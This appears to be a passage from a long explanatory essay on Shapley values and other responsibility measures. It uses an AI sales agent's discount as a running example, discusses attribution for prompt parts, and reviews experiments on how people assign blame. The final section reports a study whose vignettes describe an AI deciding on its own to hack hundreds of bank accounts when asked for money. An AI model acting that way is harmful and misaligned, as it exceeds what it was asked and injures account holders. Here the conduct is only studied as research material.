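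Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether shares could identify which direction of change would raise the output, and which inputs the model was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the effect directly by deciding which change matters, making it, and running the model again, as often as necessary.

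Their proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, so it does not directly cover parties who either contribute or hold back. The two sales agents at the start of this section show that the same problem arises with such all-or-nothing choices, because they have identical shares but respond differently when the developer withdraws.

### Causal versions of the Shapley value

These criticisms date from 2020 to 2023. Since 2020, researchers have also developed versions of the Shapley value that build causal knowledge into the value function. In do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues studied in 2022, v(S) is the expected outcome after an intervention that sets the variables in S to their actual values. The intervention is made in a causal model of the world, so anything that depends on those variables changes too. An input that is correlated with the outcome but doesn't affect it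 gets no share.

In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) argue that the effects of interventions are not enough to explain a particular event, because they average over all the circumstances in which someone might intervene. Their counterfactual Shapley values keep the circumstances of the actual case. For a set of variables Z, they compare what happened with what would have happened if Z had taken its values from a randomly chosen case, while everything outside Z that doesn't depend on Z stayed the same. They use the average difference, which they call the natural total effect of Z, as the value function. As in any Shapley value, they then average each variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables can be added.

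They tested the method on images of coloured digits in which colour was correlated with the digit. Ordinary Shapley values were identical for a classifier that could use colour and one that received only grey images. Interventional values distinguished the two, but they gave colour a positive share even for zeros, which were always white and so could not be affected by a change of hue. The counterfactual values for colour were consistent with 0 in these cases. In a second test, on photographs of faces, one classifier used smiles to judge whether a mouth was open and another had been trained not to. Only the counterfactual values distinguished these two classifiers.

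Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, repair a different fault. In their example, a doctor uses a blood glucose reading to judge whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Suppose the reading is 130. If the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so diabetes is likely. If the patient ate 110 units, a reading of 129 is normal for a healthy person. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. The ordinary Shapley value turns this into a negative share for carbohydrates, as if a large breakfast protected people from the disease.

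Statisticians call this collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both affect the glucose reading, and looking only at cases with the same reading creates a false association between them. Martin and Haufe avoid it by treating the variable of interest differently from the others. They observe the variable whose importance they want to measure, and intervene on the rest:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

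Here Y is the outcome, Xⱼ the variable of interest and do(S) an intervention on the variables in S. An artificially set glucose reading carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the share of carbohydrates is 0. The glucose reading keeps a positive share, and it is more informative when we know what the patient ate.

Martin and Haufe checked the method on 3,000 randomly generated linear models. When the second variable mainly created collider bias, observing it usually changed the first variable's apparent importance a great deal, but intervening on it did not. In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and the new version reversed this. In real measurements of eight proteins, the new version preserved a slight positive association between two of them that the ordinary values had obscured or reversed.

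Martin and Haufe's method requires a causal graph of the variables, which is often hard to obtain, and the number of groups to consider grows quickly with the number of variables. More importantly for a seller who wants to change an outcome, the method measures how informative a variable is about the outcome, not what changing the variable would do. Martin and Haufe reject do-Shapley values for their example because these would give every variable a share of 0. Diabetes raises blood glucose, but tampering with the glucose reading doesn't cause or cure diabetes. Those zeros are useless to a doctor making a diagnosis, but they are correct for someone who wants to know what an intervention would achieve.

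### What the average leaves unanswered

All three repairs change the value function but keep the Shapley weights. In the discount example, v(S) already comes from interventions, so do-Shapley changes nothing and the operator's share is still 1/6.

The counterfactual version gives different numbers but has the same limitation. Suppose each party in the randomly chosen cases contributes independently with probability 1/2. Replacing only the operator's choice has no effect on the discount, because the user asked too. Replacing both requests makes the discount fail a quarter of the time. Averaged over all orders of replacement, the shares are 11/24 for the developer and 1/12 each for the operator and the user. They add up to 5/8, the difference between the actual outcome, counted as 1, and the 3/8 probability of a discount in a random case.

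The shares in this version do depend on what happened. On the day when the user says nothing, the operator's share rises to 7/24 and the user's falls to −1/12, because the user's silence made the discount less likely than it would have been with an even chance of a request. But on the original day, the operator still has a positive share for a request that made no difference by itself.

Lee and colleagues intend that result, because they want a measure that also counts overdetermining causes, such as rain and a sprinkler that both wet the grass. This is a good reason to average over coalitions when the aim is to list everything that contributed. But if some of those coalitions describe situations that a party does not face, no improvement to the value function will make the average predict what would change if that party acted differently.

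An operator who doesn't know what the next user will do may find an average over situations useful, but the weights have to come from how people behave. Suppose the developer's default always permits the discount and the operator always asks for it in the system prompt. If 10 percent of users also ask, deleting the line from the system prompt will prevent 90 percent of the discounts. If 90 percent of users ask, deleting it will prevent only 10 percent. The operator's Shapley value is 1/6 in both cases.

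The seller can measure the effect by running the agent on a sample of past conversations with the line deleted, the kind of direct test Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But in conversations that contain both requests, the seller has to remove both to see any effect, so testing one change at a time is not enough.

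## Does the share depend on how the contributors are listed?

Every calculation for the discount example so far has listed each party once. But the developer did two things: it trained the model, and it chose the default setting that permits such discounts. An analyst could list these as two contributors, T for the training and P for the permission. Both are needed, so the equation becomes

E = min(T, P, max(O, U))

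The three parties have still done the same things, and the agent still responds to them in the same way.

The Shapley values do change. Four players can join in 24 orders, and the user completes the winning coalition only by joining after T and P but before the operator. That happens in two orders (T, P, U, O and P, T, U, O), so the user's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, as does the operator's. T and P are interchangeable and get 5/12 each, so the developer's total rises from 2/3 to 5/6. In general, if the list contains k necessary items from the developer, the user's share is 1/[(k + 1)(k + 2)]. With ten items it is 1/132, and the developer has more than 98 percent of the total.

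Some other measures are more stable. The user's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2, because the user's request still becomes critical once the operator's is removed. The user's power to prevent stays at 1/3, because the user is still critical in one of three winning coalitions. The user's Banzhaf measure does change, halving from 1/4 to 1/8, but the developer's total stays at 3/4.

The analyst could also split the operator's contribution, for example into two lines of the system prompt. The effect depends on whether the agent needs both lines or only one.

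| Contributions on the list | Developer's Shapley total | Operator's Shapley total | User's Shapley value | User's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per party | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Developer's split in two, both needed | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Operator's split in two, both needed | 7/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Operator's split in two, either enough | 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

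The last row shows that the degree of responsibility also depends on how the contributors are listed. Two lines must now be removed before the user's request is critical, so the user's degree falls to 1/3.

The longer list describes a different game, with sixteen coalitions instead of eight, so the Shapley value can give different shares without mathematical inconsistency. The user's share of 1/6 is therefore relative to one list, and the analyst needs a reason for choosing that list.

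### Splitting to gain a larger share

People paid according to such shares have a motive to choose how they are listed. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study markets that pay data owners for what their data add to a machine-learning model. Suppose A's data and B's data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each owner gets 1/2. If A divides its data between two accounts, and the model needs all three accounts, each account gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3. Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by splitting.

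Under the Banzhaf measure, A does not gain by using more accounts. A's total is 1/2 with one account, 1/2 with two, and 3/8 with three. But Burnat and Davidson warn that normalising can reverse this result, as in the discount example, where splitting the developer's contribution in two raises its normalised share from 3/5 to 3/4.

When the share stands for blame, the motives reverse. The developer would want to be listed as a single entry, while the operator and the user would want each of the developer's actions listed separately.

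Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group the data into clusters, using evidence about what belongs together, and treat each cluster as one player. In tests on artificial datasets, owners who submitted copies or near-copies under several names received 1.74 times what they would have received by submitting honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with clusters. Similarity between data points reveals copying, but a market needs other evidence, such as links between accounts or identity checks, to detect an owner who splits a dataset into parts that have nothing in common. The developer's two contributions, a training run and a default setting, are also dissimilar, so only a record of who made them connects them.

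### Grouping first: the Owen value

The mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a way to build such groups into the formula in 1977. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation in two steps: the groups first play a game among themselves and receive their Shapley values, and each group then divides its amount among its members. For the second step, a member's contribution still depends on which other groups are already present. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the formula for a player i in a group B:

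Owᵢ = Σ Σ [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (b − |S| − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

Here m is the number of groups and b is the number of members of B. The first sum runs over all sets R of other groups, and Q contains every member of the groups in R. The second sum runs over all sets S of i's fellow members. Other groups therefore join only as a whole, while i's own group may be incomplete.

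The training (T) and the permission (P) can be put in one group, with the operator (O) and the user (U) each in a group of their own. The training then makes a difference only if P and at least one request are already present. The first condition has a weight of 1/2 within the group. For the second, the sets {O}, {U} and {O, U} have weights 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3. The training's Owen value is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The permission also gets 1/3, and the operator and the user get 1/6 each, which restores the old totals.

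The user's share changes because the Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. T and P are consecutive in 12 of the 24 orders. The user completes the winning coalition in the same two orders under both values, so the user's share is 2/12, or 1/6, under the Owen value and 2/24, or 1/12, under the ordinary Shapley value. The Shapley value also counts the 12 orders in which someone arrives between T and P, and the developer gets the credit in all of them.

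This result holds for any game. A group's Owen values add up to the group's Shapley value in the game between groups, however many members it has. According to *Necessary players and values* (2024), the Banzhaf-Owen value, which applies the Banzhaf measure both between and within groups, lacks this property, but a variant called the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value has it.

The Owen value keeps efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but it weakens symmetry. It requires equal shares for interchangeable players only if they are in the same group, and equal totals for interchangeable groups. If the agent needed the training, the permission and both requests, all four players would be interchangeable, with Shapley values of 1/4. The training and the permission, which share a group, would each have an Owen value of 1/6, and each request would have 1/3. These Owen values are reasonable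 for dividing credit among the parties, but odd as a measure of how much each act contributed.

### Who decides the groups

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) also study payments for data in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, but recommend the opposite remedy. They object that when groups are the players, a group's share depends on how everyone else is divided up. A contributor can exploit this by splitting its data into several groups, which they call a shell company attack. In one test they trained an image generator on four brands' logos, with thirty pictures of each, then split Google's and Sprite's pictures into two groups each. The totals for Google and Sprite rose above Vodafone's even when the task was to produce a Vodafone logo. In another test, on data about 442 people with diabetes, each of three age groups ranked most valuable under at least one way of grouping the data.

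Lee, Tang and colleagues require that a group's share stay the same however the others regroup. Only one method satisfies both this requirement and group versions of the four Shapley axioms. It treats every data point as a player and gives each group the sum of its points' values. Braham and van Hees took the same approach when they split the firms' conduct into separate discharges after one firm had bought another.

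For the discount, this remedy of adding up the units' shares gives the developer 5/6 if the training and the permission are the smallest units, while the Owen value gives it 2/3. Adding up works for datasets because a data point is a natural, countable unit, but a developer's conduct has no such unit. Splitting the training further, into collecting data, training on them and fine-tuning, would raise the developer's total again.

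The Owen value removes the dependence on units but not the need to choose groups. Here are the results for the original three players.

| Groups | Developer | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party separate | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Developer with operator | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Operator with user | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The second row would suit a company that deploys its own model. The third treats the two requests as one side of the transaction and the permission as the other. The user's share ranges from 0 to 1/4 across these groupings, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between them. A court, a regulator or a contract has to determine who counts as one party, and each party has an interest in the answer.

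Ownership is the obvious criterion, but it makes the user's share depend on who owns the companies. Suppose one company trains the model and another adds the default settings and sells the product. They count as two contributors, so the user's share is 1/12. If the second company buys the first, the user's share doubles to 1/6, although the agent and the user's request remain the same. This change makes sense if the share measures power, since two companies that decide separately are different from one that decides for both. It is hard to defend if the share is meant to measure what the user contributed to a particular discount.

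### What it means for a contributor to be absent

Defining v requires a list of contributors and a value for every case in which some of them are missing. If the operator's system prompt is missing, the agent could, for example, run with a blank prompt, the developer's standard prompt, or another operator's prompt. The earlier calculations assumed that an absent operator neither asks for the discount nor prevents it.

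Suppose instead that the developer's standard prompt instructs the agent to follow the seller's price policy and refuse customers who want more. If that prompt replaces the operator's, the user's request no longer succeeds without the operator. The replacement could also come from a randomly chosen operator, with one in four operators asking for the discount and the rest not mentioning it.

| What replaces the operator's prompt | Developer | Operator | User |
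|---|---|---|---|
| A blank | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A standard prompt that forbids the discount | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A random operator's prompt | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The operator's share is four times as large in the second row as in the third, for the same prompt on the same day. Mu and Najib made a similar choice when they assumed that cars outside a coalition would do their best to avoid the crash.

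The choice of baseline depends on the question. A seller deciding whether to remove its prompt needs to know what the agent would do with whatever would replace that prompt. Someone judging whether this operator did worse than others would compare it with a typical operator. A blank prompt is a convenient baseline, but few companies would deploy a sales agent with one.

The training raises a harder problem, because without it there is no agent. The seller would probably have used a rival's model or a human salesperson instead, and either might have granted a forbidden discount too. So 0 may be the wrong value for that outcome without the training, even though a missing agent grants nothing. For other outcomes, such as the accuracy of the agent's answers, there is nothing to measure without the model.

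Lee, Tang and colleagues encounter this problem with small sets of training data, from which a language model learns nothing useful. They reject filling the gaps with zeros or random values because this could badly distort the shares. Instead, they add uninformative data, such as real examples with shuffled labels, until each set is large enough to train on. An analyst could similarly replace a model's special training with a plain base model, but this changes the question to what the special training added.

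The analyst could also count only the orders in which training comes first, since nobody can set defaults or write prompts for a model that doesn't exist. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* offers a general method for contributions that must come in a certain order. In the four-player version of the discount example, counting only the training-first orders restores the user's 1/6 and the developer's 2/3. But the permission now gets all of the developer's share and the training gets 0, because the training always comes first and so never completes a winning coalition.

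### Shares for the parts of a prompt

Researchers who calculate shares for parts of a prompt have to make these choices explicitly, because they run the model on each combination. They also have to deal with random output, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined which Shapley axioms still hold under this randomness. They used the model's response to an empty prompt as the baseline and compared four methods.

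| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new run for every comparison | fails | holds | holds |
| Shapley value, one stored run per coalition | holds | holds | holds |
| Shapley value within a sliding window | fails | fails | holds |
| Removing one part at a time | fails | holds | holds |

Efficiency fails in the first row because the formula uses each coalition's value several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it, and these terms cancel only if the value is the same each time. Suppose the agent refuses the discount in the one run that measures what the user adds to {D, O}, and behaves normally in every other run. The user then seems to make a difference in that run. Because this difference has a weight of 1/3, the user's share rises from 1/6 to 1/2 and the shares add up to 4/3 instead of 1.

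Storing one run per coalition restores the axioms, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. The shares then reflect only one random set of answers. Averaging many runs and storing the averages would avoid much of this, but would take more computation. The null player result is also weaker than it sounds, because the axiom gives a part of the prompt a share of 0 only if adding that part never changes the measured value. With random output, even a useless part will rarely meet that condition.

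The sliding window saves time by calculating shares for a few neighbouring parts at once while keeping the rest of the prompt in place. It violates symmetry, so a party's share can depend on the order of the list. With a window of two and the parties listed as developer, operator, user, the operator gets 1/4 and the user 1/2. If the user is listed before the operator, the user gets 1/4 and the operator 1/2.

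Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. Each symptom was a player, and a coalition's value was the similarity between the answer to its symptoms and the answer to the full list. The method with stored runs stayed closest to the full Shapley calculation as the number of symptoms varied, while removing one symptom at a time agreed with it less consistently. But the full calculation used as the standard was itself random, and a coalition's value is higher when its answer resembles the original one, even if the original diagnosis was wrong.

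Sometimes two parts of a prompt cannot be present together. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to complete "3+2=". Before the question they put one of seven instructions, or none, and they included or left out each of ten worked examples, five of them wrong. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. They scored each prompt by the probability that the next token was "5", divided by that probability for the question alone.

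Since no prompt contains more than one of the instructions, they adjusted the Shapley formula to average each part's effect only over prompts that it could join. This is sensible, but it leaves no full coalition, so efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the full coalition's value, loses its meaning.

Wrong examples lowered the scores of both models, and correct ones mostly raised them. The effects of instructions were less predictable. Telling the model to pretend to be a math expert sharply lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score and slightly raised Mistral-7B's, while the false instruction to add by subtracting slightly raised both. Effects also depended on what else was in the prompt, since a second wrong example often lowered scores less than the first.

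Lauziere and colleagues also fitted a regression that gives each part one fixed effect, and they take the almost perfect correlation between its estimates and the Shapley values (0.969 and 0.997) as support for their approach. But in an experiment that runs every combination once, such an estimate is an average of the part's effects, much like the Banzhaf measure. The agreement therefore shows mainly that the choice of weights mattered little here. The choice of baseline mattered more. The question alone has a score of 1 by definition, but the regression estimates it at 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B, so effects averaged over thousands of prompts with many parts poorly predicted the score of a prompt with almost none.

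Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, calculated exact Banzhaf values for four parts of a prompt. He studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull estimates towards it. A typical prompt mentions a wheel that landed on 10 or 65, asks whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is larger or smaller than that number, and then asks for an estimate. The four parts are the scene, the comparison, the final question and the number. Four parts give only sixteen subsets, so he could run them all on six small open models, leaving absent parts blank. The value of each subset was the log probability of each answer from 0% to 100%.

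Higher numbers usually led to higher estimates, but the number's average Banzhaf value did not always rise too, and in GPT-Neo-125M it often fell. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that a shift in behaviour and a change in attribution are distinct aspects of a model's sensitivity. The choice of baseline helps explain the difference, because the behavioural test compares 65 with 10, while the Banzhaf value compares each number with a blank, which leaves the sentence about the wheel without a result. The average also covers all 101 answers, so a gain for high answers can cancel a loss for low ones. Comparing two numbers directly is a better way to find out what changing the number would do.

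### When the outcome is a plain yes or no

Even with an agreed list and baseline, the axioms may not justify the formula. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, make this argument about databases, where researchers use the Shapley value to measure how much each stored fact contributes to a query's answer. A numerical answer can serve as v, and for yes-or-no answers researchers usually count yes as 1 and no as 0, as in the discount game.

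Bienvenu and colleagues find only two of the four axioms clearly desirable in this setting: interchangeable facts should have equal scores, and irrelevant facts should score 0. They think additivity makes no sense here, as with voting games, because two successes add up to 2. Dubey's replacement axiom for voting games avoids the sum, but they see no obvious reason to want it in a measure of responsibility. They also question efficiency, because it fixes the total at 1, so any new relevant fact changes the scores of the others.

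Without those two axioms, the proof that the Shapley value is the only suitable measure no longer applies. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore ask what else a good measure should do, and start with a case that counts against the degree of responsibility, which database researchers call causal responsibility. The answer is yes if fact e₀ is present, or if e₁ and e₂ both are. This is the same structure as the agent that grants the discount if the operator orders it, or if the developer permits it and the user asks. All three facts therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although e₀ seems to contribute more and has the largest Shapley value.

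They propose two principles for such cases. Other things being equal, a fact should score higher if it belongs to smaller minimal supports, and also if it belongs to more of them. A minimal support is a set of facts that is enough for a yes and contains nothing superfluous. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf measure satisfy both principles, but so does a simpler measure:

score of a fact = Σ 1 / (size of the minimal support)

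where the sum runs over the minimal supports that contain the fact. In the example, e₀ scores 1 and the other two score 1/2 each. In a follow-up, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, ask why a database counts a sole dish as fish-based. It has three minimal supports, {f₁, f₂}, {f₃, f₄, f₅} and {f₃, f₆, f₇}. By the formula, f₁ and f₂ score 1/2 each, f₃ scores 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and f₄ to f₇ score 1/3 each.

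This measure is also a Shapley value, but of a different game, in which a coalition's value is the number of minimal supports it contains, rather than 1 whenever it succeeds. That game is the sum of simpler games, one for each minimal support. In each simpler game, the members of the support are interchangeable and everyone else is a null player, so each of the support's k members gets 1/k. Because the Shapley value is additive, summing these shares across the simpler games gives the formula.

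The discount has two minimal supports, {D, O} and {D, U}, so the developer scores 1 and the operator and the user score 1/2 each. The new game is the one used to derive the operator's 1/6, in which the full coalition is worth 2. Here, that value is the number of separate ways the discount could come about.

Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that any weighting of minimal supports by size, not only 1/k, gives the Shapley values of some game. An analyst can give three two-fact supports more weight than one fact that suffices alone, or less, and get Shapley values either way. Calling a number a Shapley value therefore does little to justify it until the analyst has defended the game behind it. Bienvenu and colleagues see no conceptual reason to think that their measure explains an answer better than the usual one, but it is simpler to explain and, for many common queries, much faster to compute.

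The new measure assumes that adding a fact never turns a yes into a no. The discount rule meets this condition, but a real agent might not, since a suspicious request from a user can make it refuse something it would otherwise grant. Where the condition holds, adding another possible source of requests doesn't lower anyone's score. If a reseller can also ask for the discount, the operator still scores 1/2, whereas its ordinary Shapley value falls to 1/12. But the measure does depend on how the analyst lists the developer's contributions. If the training and the permission are listed separately, each minimal support has three members, so the operator's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the developer's total rises from 1 to 4/3.

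## Do the numbers match how people and courts assign responsibility?

The axioms do not determine which measure to use, so one might choose the measure closest to the judgements people and courts already make. Psychologists have tested Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility against people's judgements since 2010, mostly with team games. Economists have tested the Shapley value by asking people to divide money.

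### Blame in team games

In the first of these tests, reported in *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people play ten rounds of a computer game, each in a team with three computer players. Everyone had twelve seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participants then saw how far off each player was and rated, from 0 to 10, how responsible each one was for the team's win or loss. The rule for winning differed between groups of participants. One rule added up the players' errors, another made the team lose if anyone was off by more than two, and a third made it win if anyone got the exact number.

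Suppose the four errors are 4, 1, 2 and 3, and the team loses because two players were off by more than two. The but-for test gives every player 0, because correcting one large error alone would not have saved the team. The degree of responsibility gives those two players 1/2 each, or 5 on the scale, and the others 0. A third model matches blame to the size of the error. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 for the degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. The degree of responsibility fit 52 participants best, and matching fit the other 17 best. But people also gave more blame for larger errors when the size made no difference to the result, which the degree of responsibility does not predict.

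This is good evidence that people do not judge by the but-for test alone. It is weaker evidence about the Shapley value, which Gerstenberg and Lagnado did not test. If any one of several failures is enough for a loss, and the players are the people who failed, the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility give the same numbers.

In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) used teams whose members had different roles. In one version, the team needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed at a clicking task. After a loss, participants blamed A more if only C had succeeded than if only B had. They took into account that B could stand in for A but C could not, since dividing a fixed amount of blame by the number of failures would have given A the same share in both cases. In a second version, where C could stand in for A but B could not, the pattern reversed.

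The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility rank A's cases in the first version in the same order.

| Who failed | A's degree of responsibility | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| All four | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| A, C and D | 1/4 | 0 |

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value differ when all four players fail and we compare them with one another. Each player has a degree of 1/3, but the Shapley values are 5/12 each for C and D and 1/12 each for A and B. Participants did blame C and D more. This supports Baier and colleagues' objection that the degree considers only the nearest case in which a player is critical. Zultan and colleagues responded by extending the degree to count several such cases.

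### Being needed beforehand

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, asked 40 people how critical a player was to a team that had not yet played. They compared the answers with several models, including the Banzhaf measure, which had a correlation of 0.62. A much simpler rule reached 0.97. It gives 1 to a player the team cannot do without, and divides 1 equally among players who can replace one another.

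The Banzhaf measure matched participants' judgments poorly because it doesn't distinguish a team that needs everyone to succeed from one that needs only one player to succeed. In a team of three, each player's Banzhaf measure is 1/4 in both cases, and the Shapley value is 1/3 in both. Participants thought a player was far more critical when the team needed everyone.

The same people then rated the player's responsibility for actual results. When the player's importance to the team stayed the same, ratings were 48 if two other results would have had to change before the player was decisive, and 82 if none would. Importance also affected the ratings. In two cases with the same degree of responsibility, 1/2, the average rating was 25 for a less important player and 66 for a more important one.

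The result hardest to reconcile with the degree comes from teams in which all four players failed. If one success was enough, each player could have won the game alone and has a degree of 1. If the team needed all four successes, no single player could have changed the result and each has a degree of 1/4. Participants held the player more responsible in the second team. In *Attributing Responsibility*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) treat such judgements, which hold people responsible even though their contribution made no relevant difference, as a major limitation of the existing models.

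A model that combined a player's importance beforehand with the degree of responsibility correlated at 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 for the degree alone. Lagnado and colleagues chose the weights to fit these same ratings, so some improvement was inevitable, but importance also explains the cases that the degree ranks in the wrong order. They conclude that people do not divide a fixed sum of responsibility. Several players can each get a high rating for the same result, which counts against efficiency as a description of such judgements.

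The order of contributions also matters. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found in *When contributions make a difference* that when players contributed one after another, the last one received less blame or credit if the team's result was already settled. The Shapley value does not reflect this effect unless the analyst changes the game.

### Dividing money

Dividing money is a fairer test of the Shapley value because the shares have to add up to the total. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people with no stake in the result to divide earnings among three others. Their introductory example is a trio of musicians who can earn $900 together. The first and second could earn $800 without the third, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None of them can play alone. The Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200, respectively.

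On average, people chose a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split. The weight on the Shapley value was about 37 percent when the earnings came from a quiz and about 55 percent when people read stories about musicians. With a 55 percent weight, the trio would receive roughly $355, $300 and $245. With a 37 percent weight, the developer in the discount game would get 0.46 instead of 2/3, and the operator and the user would get 0.27 each. Average choices satisfied symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the null player axiom, because people gave money to someone who added nothing to any group.

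Nobody in those games could earn anything alone. D'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, removed that restriction, and the Shapley value then matched people's divisions much less well. They asked online workers (75 in one experiment and 74 in another, after exclusions) to divide 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game. In one case, A could earn 2 pieces alone and the others nothing. A and B could earn 40 together, A and C 10, and B and C 12. The Shapley values are 25 for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. Most people's divisions lay between an equal split and giving everything to A, as if A's 2 pieces mattered more than what the pairs could earn.

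About 87 percent of the relevant divisions treated interchangeable players equally. Only 11 percent gave nothing to a null player, and people often changed their division between games where additivity required it to stay the same. The experiment could not test efficiency, because the website only accepted divisions that allocated all the gold.

Participants may have given null players a share without thinking they contributed anything. One participant remarked that players of such games usually share their loot evenly, whatever anyone did. People might not follow that team custom when dividing a fine. Still, anyone who defends the Shapley axioms as common sense about fairness has to explain why most people ignored two of them.

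In *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, Nizri, Azaria and Hazon hope instead to persuade people that Shapley allocations are fair. Their method splits a game into simpler games whose divisions seem fair and shows that these divisions add up to the Shapley value of the original game. The explanation relies on additivity, so it may not convince someone who would divide the combined game differently.

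### A bank hack by an AI

None of these games involved an AI agent that could choose how to carry out a request. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which British and American participants read about an AI that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much it was to blame. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

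In the first study, 50 people read that a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided on its own to hack the bank. They rated the AI at 80 for causation and the user at 42, with a similar gap for blame. The second study, with about 160 people, varied the AI's autonomy. The user ordered the hack in one version and asked only for money in another. In the third, the user just mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI chose both the goal and the means. The fourth study, also with about 160 people, added the developer to the first two of these stories. In one, the developer released the AI despite knowing from testing that it could suggest attacks on banks, and in the other, the developer had not tested it properly.

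| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 82 (87) | 62 (47) | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 51 (50) | 80 (74) | not mentioned |
| AI chooses the goal and the hack | 48 (49) | 78 (73) | not mentioned |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored a warning | 86 (88) | 54 (49) | 78 (78) |
| AI chooses the hack, developer tested too little | 38 (36) | 73 (68) | 82 (82) |

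Each cell shows the average rating for causation, followed by the rating for blame in brackets. When the AI chose the means, also choosing the goal made no significant difference.

The third study reversed the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. When the AI ordered the hack, participants rated the person at 84 for causation and the AI at 56. When the AI asked only for money and the person decided to hack the bank, the ratings were 93 and 27. When both parties intended the hack, participants rated the human as the greater cause, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When only one party chose the hack, that party got the higher rating, but a human who chose it was rated higher than an AI that did (93 compared with 80).

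Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but not of the AI. The evidence is limited. When the AI chose the hack, the user's rating for causation fell from 51 to 38, and the AI's from 80 to 73. Only the user's drop was statistically significant, and the two drops did not differ significantly from each other. When the user ordered the hack, the user's ratings for causation and blame did not fall. The comparison also uses separate studies whose stories differed in other details.

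Ratings of causation did not simply follow beliefs about who made a difference. In the story with the ignored warning, participants put the likelihood of the losses at 59 without the user, 29 without the developer and 24 without the AI. A measure of how much each party's absence would have changed the outcome would therefore rank the user last, but participants rated the user as the greatest cause. Carro and Lagnado explain the ratings by intention, broken norms and people's sense that an AI following orders has little autonomy. The value function includes none of these factors unless the analyst adds them.

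The fifth study bears on how to list the contributors. It described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the hack, splitting it this way lowered the user's causation rating from 51 to 25, although the user had made the same request. If every listed component is necessary, the user's Shapley value would also fall, from 1/2 to 1/3, while the degree of responsibility would stay at 1. But when the user ordered the hack, splitting the AI did not significantly change the user's ratings, although the Shapley value would fall there too.

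People also distinguish between deciding and carrying out a decision when both parties are companies. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) describes an experiment in which one company made the decisions about a faulty oil rig and another installed it. Participants held the first company more responsible, although the faulty rig would not have been installed without both companies.

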